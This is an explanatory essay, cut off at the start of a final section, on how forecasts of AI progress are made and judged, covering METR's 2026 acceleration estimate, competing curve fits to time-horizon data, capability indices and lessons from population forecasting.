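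A ratio of two slopes is sensitive to the endpoints of both. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and a slow baseline makes later growth look faster by comparison. The series ends with three unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says their training ended between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate of the ratio, made without these models, was 1.7. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

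METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which, added to the baseline of 1, matches the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for the effect of AI alone. Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

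Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, cut more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the cuts included most of the basis for the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR was allowed to say publicly that it had relied on the missing evidence, and it added that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder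 to check.

METR depends on companies like Anthropic for access, and according to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's authors while the work was under way, though the author turned it down. But METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it has contradicted Anthropic in public. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. The redacted report is better evidence than the company's word alone, but relying on it still requires a good deal of trust.

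The result, an estimate of 1.9, was also very close to a threshold of 2. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August it said it hadn't reached that point. The estimate's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be on either side of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

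METR's report gives no date for superintelligence or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Commentators soon supplied dates. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Zvi thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Todd, who had extended a different Anthropic series that measures how much of the company's research Claude leads. Todd found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

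Evidence from OpenAI, a rival company, points to a slower pace. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and says people are still central to the work.

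METR's report estimates only the current pace of progress, so a forecaster who wants a date must also assume how far away the endpoint is and how the pace will change. Suppose full automation of AI research is six years away at the historical rate. If the pace stays at twice that rate, the wait is three years, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a wait of 2 to 4.6 years. If the pace starts at twice the historical rate and doubles every year, the wait is about 19 months. The early dates mostly come from assuming that kind of feedback, which METR considers a significant risk but didn't measure.

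## Which curve and which scale: the disputes of 2026

The choice of endpoints moved METR's crossing date by up to eighteen months, but every version used an exponential curve. A different kind of curve through the same points can give a date many years away, or no date at all. In 2026 several people tried fitting other curves to METR's data. Others argued that the shape of the curve means little until someone justifies the vertical scale.

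### Four curves through five readings

The invented index stood at 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50 in years 0 to 4. The table compares four curves through those readings. The logistic curve levels off at 100, the top of the scale, so the table includes a threshold of 90, which that curve can cross.

| Curve | Largest miss (points) | Reaches 90 | Reaches 100 | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.3 | Year 6.5 | Year 7.0 | Year 17 |
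| Straight line | 1.6 | Year 9.5 | Year 10.9 | Year 131 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 0.9 | Year 10.4 | Never | Never |
| Hyperbola, 720/(12 − *t*) − 40 | 0.5 | Year 6.5 | Year 6.9 | Year 11.3 |

The exponential fits best, but only by about a point, and nobody can score a danger that finely. We can't tell from five readings which curve is right. The hyperbola stays near the exponential until year 7, then rises much faster and reaches infinity in year 12, when the exponential is at 317.

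The logistic also needs a ceiling, which must be guessed until growth has clearly slowed. A logistic curve stops speeding up when it reaches half its ceiling, a point called the inflection. With a ceiling of 200, the curve fits the invented index's readings as well as the exponential does and reaches its inflection in year 8.0, when it passes 100. The inflection moves to year 4.1 if the ceiling is 100, so the guessed ceiling also determines when the slowdown starts.

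### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve in their original paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

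Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits its trend to their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10% miss on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, while a 50% miss on GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds only 4. The raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025, whereas a logarithmic fit gives a 10% miss the same weight for every model. The logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its trend to minimise that error.

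Later models soon passed this logistic's ceiling, which is twice its height at the June inflection. The curve runs close to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and was lower in June, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the paper, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Even the bottom of METR's interval, 5 hours, is above the fitted ceiling. A logistic with a much higher ceiling could still be right, just as one with a ceiling of 200 fits the invented index.

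Ge and colleagues also built a two-part model that multiplies an AI system's base ability by a boost from reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. They proved that a product of several such curves with staggered inflections grows roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection, and then flattens. Their fit put the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's 137 minutes every seven months gives about seven hours by then, or ten and a half on METR's newer tasks, and Opus 4.6 had passed both figures by February. In November, Kinniment and colleagues were still reporting rapid improvement.

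The fits have predicted later results poorly, but Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their argument about causes has held up better. If each technique eventually stops producing gains, exponential growth lasts only as long as new techniques with similar gains keep arriving, and the chart can't show whether they will.

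### Equal scores, different futures

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. Here, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. METR's own method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis lets their difficulty differ. It then tries four curves for the growth of ability over time. Linear growth in ability gives exponential growth in the time horizon, because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. A quadratic and a power law allow faster growth, and a saturating curve has a ceiling.

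To compare them, the reanalysis uses a score called ELPD-LOO, short for expected log predictive density with leave-one-out. The idea is to hide each result in turn, fit the model to the rest, and record the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the hidden result. If the model gave an 80% chance of success, a success scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, and a failure scores ln 0.2, or −1.61. ELPD-LOO is the sum of these values over all results, and higher is better.

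The four totals differ by at most about six points. Testing at least 14 AI models on 228 tasks gives more than 3,000 results, so the best shape gave each result a probability only about 0.2% higher, on average, than the worst shape did. The score also tests how well a curve fills gaps in existing data, which is much easier than predicting how future models will perform.

| Shape of ability over time | Month-long tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
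|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Forecasters have considered the 125-year threshold for the Automated Coder. Excluding the saturating curve, the curves' predicted dates differ by ten months for month-long tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The intervals are too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human times as exactly known. The reanalysis also included a curve with a finite end date, but the estimated date stayed close to the initial assumption, so the data held almost no information about it.

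A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out models that predate the newer task set, and that some of the curves would fit those models poorly. A second run with all the data narrowed the gap between the scores to about three points, though none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the series well.

The reanalysis also estimated that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because METR estimated rather than measured the human times for some tasks, which makes their difficulty look more scattered. The straight-line version puts 80% success on month-long tasks at February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty and October 2030 for a random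 one.

The growth rate is more certain if we accept the exponential. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, that shifts a crossing date by only about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias with the public data. If METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too.

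### The case for an infinite horizon

The AI Futures Project prefers a curve that grows faster than an exponential. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system's horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never becomes infinite, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. Intuitively, moving from one-year projects to two-year projects may also take less new skill than moving from one hour to two, because someone who can run a one-year project already knows how to plan and recover from mistakes.

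A simple version makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. Suppose the horizon starts at 4.8 hours and the first doubling takes 4.3 months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

$$4.3 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.3}{1-0.9} = 43 \text{ months}.$$

The horizon reaches a working month after 18 months, rather than 22 with a constant doubling time, and 125 working years after 35 months rather than 67. The small bend in the curve hardly changes the date of the nearer threshold but almost halves the time to the distant one.

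The argument shows that the horizon must become infinite if AI ever surpasses people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. The last doublings are also hard to explain. In this example the fortieth takes about two days, far too little time to train a new model. AI that speeds up its own development might help explain such fast doublings, but the AI Futures Project counts that effect separately, so it can't also justify the bend.

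Kokotajlo found in December 2025 that replacing his faster curve with a pure exponential moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave a date of 2030. He wasn't sure the comparison was fair, because someone who believes in the exponential might also read time horizons differently and choose another threshold.

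He also doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of the bend. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, although nobody expects their scores to go to infinity, and he expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, so the series is two exponentials with a kink between them. A smooth accelerating curve fits such a series well, but the date it gives is much too early if the second rate doesn't last.

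### An infinity that depends on the human baseline

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the infinite horizon more precisely. It measures the longest task at which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also failed some tasks, and failed longer ones more often. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continue exponentially, the horizon reaches month-long tasks in December 2026 on the human-relative measure and in November 2030 on METR's.

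Suppose the log-odds of success on a task of $t$ minutes are $a - b\log_2 t$, where $b$ says how steeply reliability falls as tasks get longer. With $m$ for the AI model and $h$ for the humans, the two lines cross at a horizon $H$ given by

$$\log_2 H = \frac{a_m-a_h}{b_m-b_h}.$$

When the AI model's reliability falls no more steeply than the humans' does, the denominator reaches zero and the human-relative horizon becomes infinite. The human slope was 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58, which gave a horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a slope of 0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

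The post warns against taking that figure seriously, and the figure is sensitive to the human baseline. The fitted human success rate on 16-hour tasks was only 22%, and METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, which nobody has tested, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon shrinks to 35.9 minutes, reversing the order of the two models by putting it slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4.

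On a hyperbola fitted before Opus 4.5, AI would overtake the measured human baseline at every task length in September 2026. Assuming that humans succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks moved the date to December 2026, and assuming 80% moved it to April 2027. Under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, the hyperbola received 99% of the support and the exponential 1% when AI was measured relative to humans. On METR's own horizon, the hyperbola received 45% and the exponential 55%. These results leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and are very sensitive to which models the fit includes. They suggest that AI was catching up with a weak human baseline, which requires much less than unlimited skill.

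### A straight line on another chart

Epoch AI's capability index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI models). Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The table shows this index alongside the rounded time horizons Lee gives for four of the same models.

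| Model | Released | Epoch's index | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 7.5 |

The index rose by 29 points while the horizon grew 180-fold, but these are largely the same picture with a different vertical axis. Epoch assumes that a model with capability $C$ achieves a score of

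$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $a$ is the steepness. Put the logarithm of the time horizon in place of $C$ and the logarithm of the task length in place of $D$, and this is METR's formula. Epoch's index does the job of the logarithm of the horizon, so when one chart shows a straight line we should expect an exponential on the other. The match isn't exact. A doubling of the horizon went with about five index points between GPT-4 and o1, but with only 2.5 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR could measure only roughly.

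Neither chart can settle whether AI capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially. That would require at least an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal differences mean equal amounts anywhere on the scale. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another would also require a true zero. Epoch's index has no true zero because Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

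The index's S-shaped formula determines which gains count as equal. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A slightly different S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in the same order, but space them differently. For example, squaring the series 1, 2, 3, 4 turns a straight line into an accelerating curve, 1, 4, 9, 16, without changing the order, so if we know only which model is better, we have no reason to prefer either version.

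To justify equal spacing, Epoch would need benchmarks that all separate strong and weak models equally sharply. A one-point gain would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Real benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models, and even a perfect set would measure only success on benchmarks. The choice of tests may also explain some of the acceleration from 6 points a year to 14. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the first reasoning models, which are particularly good at such tasks. Other measures also sped up, so the choice of tests is unlikely to explain all of it.

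Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but a minute of human time doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

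This makes the recent acceleration look stronger. By Lee's figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, while the leading models crossed most of the range where doublings are easier. It then doubled about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6, even though each doubling was harder.

### "5,000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extended METR's 80% horizon at a doubling time of about seven months and concluded that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. The arithmetic is sound, since a 5,000-fold increase is about 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

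The 5,000-fold growth in this projection is in task length. If GPT-4's 80% horizon was about a minute, the projected AI would complete software tasks of about 83 hours, or two working weeks, four times out of five. That would be a remarkable system, but we wouldn't call a programmer who can handle a two-week job 5,000 times more capable than one who can only handle a one-minute job. At five index points per doubling, the same progress would be about 60 points on Epoch's scale, which nobody would read as a 5,000-fold gain.

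Treating horizon length as a direct measure of capability also gives odd results for the past. Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's, which was nearly five hours. By that measure, less than three months of development advanced capability more than the whole previous history of computing had.

O'Neill and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written in November 2026, argues that it doesn't, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than a benchmark and AI can complete only much shorter tasks. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart implied. Changing the kind of task can therefore change the horizon's growth rate as well as its level, which is a more serious problem for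 a crossing date than any rescaling of the same results.

### A countdown based on counting papers

Cam Pedersen made these choices unusually easy to see in a half-joking exercise. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, took five series about AI:

- scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
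- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour in the previous twelve months

He put each on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a hyperbola,

$$y = \frac{k}{t_s-t}+c,$$

where $t_s$ is the date on which the curve reaches infinity. Each series has its own $k$ and $c$, but all five share the same $t_s$.

Fitting all the series together produced no date. Over a few years of data, a hyperbola with a very distant end date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit most of the series best. The best end date was therefore always the latest one that Pedersen allowed the computer to try. He then checked each series separately for a finite date that fit better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had one. It fell on a Tuesday in 2034, and he published it with a countdown displayed to the millisecond.

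Pedersen checked the result by dropping one series at a time and fitting again. Dropping the papers moved the date back to the edge of the search, but dropping any one of the other four series didn't change it. Copilot's share of code couldn't have affected the date, because that series had only two points and a curve with an adjustable $k$ and $c$ can pass through any two points exactly. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

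He reasonably concluded that the countdown measures researchers' excitement about AI, while the measures of the technology itself were growing linearly. But even for the papers, his test shows only that the count curves upwards. The invented index also passes the test, with a best-fit end date of about year 12, but an exponential curve, which has no end date, fits its readings just as well. A count of papers growing exponentially, or in the early part of a logistic curve, could therefore also produce an exact end date.

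Dropping one series at a time is still an easy and useful check for any index used to project a date. It would have shown how much the invented index's date depends on its fast component.

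## Telling a trend line from a prediction, 1972 to 2026

Cam Pedersen's countdown to a Tuesday in 2034 was half a joke, but anyone who saw only the clock could have taken it for a prediction. Demographers were already arguing about this kind of misreading in 1972. That year, in *On Future Population*, Nathan Keyfitz pointed out that official statisticians call their figures projections, while most people who use them treat them as forecasts. Hoem (1972), replying from Norway's statistics office in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts*, agreed that users do this but disagreed with Keyfitz about the remedy.

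### How forecasts became projections

*The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (Keyfitz, 1984) traces the distinction between projections and predictions to an embarrassment for statistical offices. P. K. Whelpton, who pioneered the modern method, had called his figures estimates. In the mid-1940s the birth rate unexpectedly rose, and the official figures soon looked badly wrong. Statistical offices couldn't stop publishing them, because demand was strong, but they worried that the public would start to distrust census counts too. By calling the figures projections, an office could say that it had only worked out the consequences of stated assumptions.

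Users kept reading projections as forecasts because they reasoned that an office wouldn't have chosen its assumptions unless it found them plausible. Keyfitz described the arrangement as a useful fiction because it protected the office and still gave planners their numbers. By the early 1980s the United Nations had largely abandoned this arrangement and described its middle projection as more likely than the others. The US Census Bureau still stated only its assumptions, such as net immigration of 450,000 people a year.

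Climate scientists distinguish predictions from projections by what goes into the calculation. The IPCC's current glossary, reproduced in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, defines a prediction as an estimate, usually with probabilities, of how the climate will actually develop over the next seasons or decades from a particular starting state. A projection is a simulated response to a scenario of future emissions.

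### Whether the condition is an excuse

Conditional wording makes most sense when people control the condition. A government choosing between emissions policies needs to know what would follow from each, and to make a single prediction, a forecaster would have to guess which one it will pick. A projection that assumes one policy isn't wrong just because the government picks another. Hoem thought population forecasters should go further and build policy into their models, because leaving it out was one of the main reasons their forecasts were wrong.

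But stating a date's condition doesn't tell readers why the maker chose that condition. When readers see several scenarios together, they can tell that someone had to choose among them. A countdown can show only one scenario, and it suggests that the condition will hold. The maker of the Singularity Index avoids this problem by publishing no date.

Keyfitz argued in 1981 that demographers can't be blamed for missing the population 20 years ahead, any more than geologists can be blamed for unannounced earthquakes, but that they are responsible for telling the public how large their errors are likely to be. He had compared more than a thousand population forecasts with the results, and found two-to-one odds that the true growth rate would lie within 0.4 percentage points of the forecast. An error of that size changes the total by about 8% over 20 years. Over a century, it makes the population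 49% larger or 33% smaller than forecast, so he thought such forecasts gave almost no information about the population a hundred years ahead.

### What a reader can check

A prediction needs an event that people can agree has happened, even if they disagree about everything else. "Less than a million square kilometres of Arctic sea ice in September 2030" qualifies, because satellite measurements will show whether it happened. The Automated Coder is harder to check, because its definition depends on what an AI company would rather do without, and outsiders can't observe that preference. The event also needs a deadline, because without one, a claim like "AI will escape human control" can never be proved wrong, however long it goes unfulfilled.

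The maker should then give a probability, or a range of dates with a probability attached. But a single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. Four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judged by the three visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

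In the same way, an expert who puts AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. The answers would help a policymaker decide whether to fund more research. They can't replace the probability, though, because a range from 1/6 to 4/6 fits so many possible results that it's hard to score.

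Readers also need to know what would make an index's maker change the date. Copernicus refits the same line as new temperatures come in, so its projected date for 1.5°C moves by a known rule. A maker without a rule can keep postponing the date and never be proved wrong. The 1972 resource index would postpone its date automatically wherever reserves grew as fast as use. Each published date therefore needs its own score, including dates its makers have since replaced.

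A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. If someone believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2.$$

The expected score has derivative $2(p-q)$ with respect to $p$, so it is lowest when $p=q$. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

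The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI speed-up that METR reported in the autumn of 2026. If METR's estimate is right, a stated 4% gets a Brier score of $0.96^2$, or 0.92, where lower is better. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence against the model, because an event with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. Ruling out bad luck takes dozens of scored forecasts.

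Demographers can hardly collect that many. Keyfitz noted that they learn how a forecast turned out after 20 or 30 years, about the length of a career. Economists, he noted, find out within months and can correct their methods. Forecasters who predict distant dates can test their method sooner by also using it to predict nearer events.

They can also bet. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers bets to anyone who disagrees with a forecast in AI 2027, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on something important. Betting also helps because both sides must first agree on how to tell who won.

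### What an interval leaves out

Makers who publish a range often give a confidence interval for the fitted line, which is narrower than a prediction interval for a future reading. For a line through $n$ readings at times $x_i$, with average time $\bar{x}$ and typical scatter $s$, the confidence interval at time $x$ extends this far on either side:

$$t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

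The prediction interval extends

$$t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

Here $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the number of readings and the chosen probability. The extra 1 allows for the new reading's scatter around the line. More data shrink the other two terms but don't change the 1, so with a long series the confidence interval can become very narrow while the readings scatter as widely as before.

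An exponential fitted to the invented index of 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50 reaches 100.2 in year 7, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.4 to 104.2 and a prediction interval of 95.7 to 104.9. Both intervals are narrow, but they assume that the exponential is the right curve. A straight line fitted to the same five readings gives 71 in year 7, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 gives 73. Both of these curves come within two points of every reading, yet their year-7 values are more than 20 points below either interval.

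Hoem had sorted the errors in population forecasts into six levels, roughly from less to more serious. The first three are errors in the data and estimates, pure chance, and year-to-year fluctuations in birth and death rates, all of which a statistician can measure from past data. The other three are gradual social changes that the model misses, sudden shifts caused by events such as wars or medical breakthroughs, and a seriously wrong model. Such intervals, when based on the first three levels, cover the milder errors and omit the more serious ones.

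Keyfitz wanted statistical offices to publish standard errors, which measure how far off a forecast is likely to be. Hoem objected that they would suggest better knowledge than anyone had. Keyfitz's later count of errors in past forecasts partly answers this objection, because it includes failures for all six kinds of reason. But this approach needs a stock of old forecasts, which a new kind of index doesn't have.

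### Back-tests and competitions

A forecaster without a track record can build one by back-testing. In a back-test with a moving start, the tester makes a forecast using only data up to 1960, compares it with what happened, then repeats the process from 1970, 1980 and so on. Testing from several starting points makes it less likely that a poor method will look good by luck.

The table shows two projections of world population based on United Nations estimates. One continues the growth rate of the previous ten years for another twenty. The other reduces that rate by a tenth every decade.

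| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Unchanged growth (billions) | Slowing growth (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 1990 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 1990 | 2010 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Projecting from 1960 with unchanged growth looks almost perfect, but the same method gives results that are too high from every later starting year. Its average error across all five starting years is 4.7%, compared with 2.6% when growth is assumed to slow. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who chooses the second method today already knows that growth slowed.

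Forecasting competitions remove that advantage, because the entrants can't see the outcomes. In the M4 competition of 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues asked entrants to forecast 100,000 series, many of them from business and economics. A standard method that continues the latest trend unchanged missed by 13.8% on average, compared with 12.7% for a version in which the trend gradually flattens. Even a method that assumed no trend did better than the unchanged trend, missing by 13.1%.

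This makes a flattening trend a good default when nobody knows much about a series. But the differences are modest, and very few of the series can have grown like AI time horizons.

### Two AI forecasts in 2026

AI progress has so far been an exception to that default. METR's March 2025 trend line had horizons doubling every seven months. The best model at the time, released in February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the table extends the line from there.

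| Model | Released | Horizon on the 2025 line | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The trend line was barely within the interval for the first model and well below the interval for the second. METR changed its tasks between the two, but that explains little of the gap. A flattening trend would have been even less accurate.

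It is too early to check the range of dates that Kwa and colleagues gave for month-long tasks, but if the growth rate since 2023 continues, the trend would cross that threshold about a year before the range begins.

AI 2027, by contrast, was too fast, as actual progress in 2025 ran at only 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. The group describes this as the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. April 2027 is 24 months after the scenario was published. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching the same point would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 65% it would take 37 months, until May 2028.

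Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than METR's unchanged trend and slower than in a scenario that assumed acceleration. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again, and it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether its latest revision went too far.

### An index that dropped its risk tiers

Some index makers have begun to test their trends before publishing them. *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (Hung, 2026) scores 24 countries on how many animals their food systems use, how well they could enforce animal welfare law, and how far their research favours automating farms over studying welfare. An earlier version sorted the countries into four tiers, from Critical to Low, and projected their scores to 2030.

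Hung withdrew the tiers because their boundaries came from the author and not from the data. A clustering method found two groups instead of four, and those two didn't differ significantly in their overall scores. Hung also withdrew the earlier projections because the software chose a model from only 13 yearly readings, and for most countries it just carried the average forward.

The new version fits a straight line to each country's scores from 2010 to 2022, gives a 95% prediction interval for 2030, and tests whether the slope differs from zero. Only ten of the 24 slopes differ significantly from zero. China has the highest projected score, but its slope narrowly misses significance. Hung makes no claim about which countries will score higher or lower by 2030.

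The number of slopes that pass still depends on the scale. Hung scores each measure against the highest and lowest country of the same year, so a country's line shows only its movement relative to the others. With one fixed scale for all 13 years, 21 slopes pass instead of 10. Most of the rise on that scale comes from the research measures, and Hung says their link to any harm to animals is an assumption.

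Hung also rebuilt the index 46 times with different scales, weights, components and countries. Doubling the weight on animal use moved Nigeria nine places in the ranking. But Hung compared the rankings across rebuilds, not the slopes, and the 2030 intervals don't account for any of these changes.

### Rules for reading the economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should move if AI sets off explosive economic growth. They include productivity growth, real interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Nordhaus, the critic of *The Limits to Growth*, proposed six such indicators in 2021. The lab kept three, dropped two because they are hard to measure, and dropped one because it could move either way.

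The lab fits each indicator's trend using only data up to 2019. It then simulates later values as if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 trend level, with its usual fluctuations. If the latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, the lab counts it as strong evidence of transformation. From the 80th to the 95th percentile it counts as mild evidence, and at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

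Because the lab has published these cut-offs, it can't quietly adjust them to suit next month's figures. Publication is less of a safeguard for earlier figures. The lab's method draws on research from 2025, so several years of data after 2019 were already available when it set the cut-offs.

The flat baseline is the most debatable choice. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends. They count as strong evidence because they are measured against their 2010 level, but they might look ordinary against those trends. The lab chose a flat baseline so that a persistent trend would count. Six of the 12 indicators reached the 80th percentile, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance, but the flat baseline favours rising indicators, and several of the 12 overlap.

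### Thresholds from expected harm

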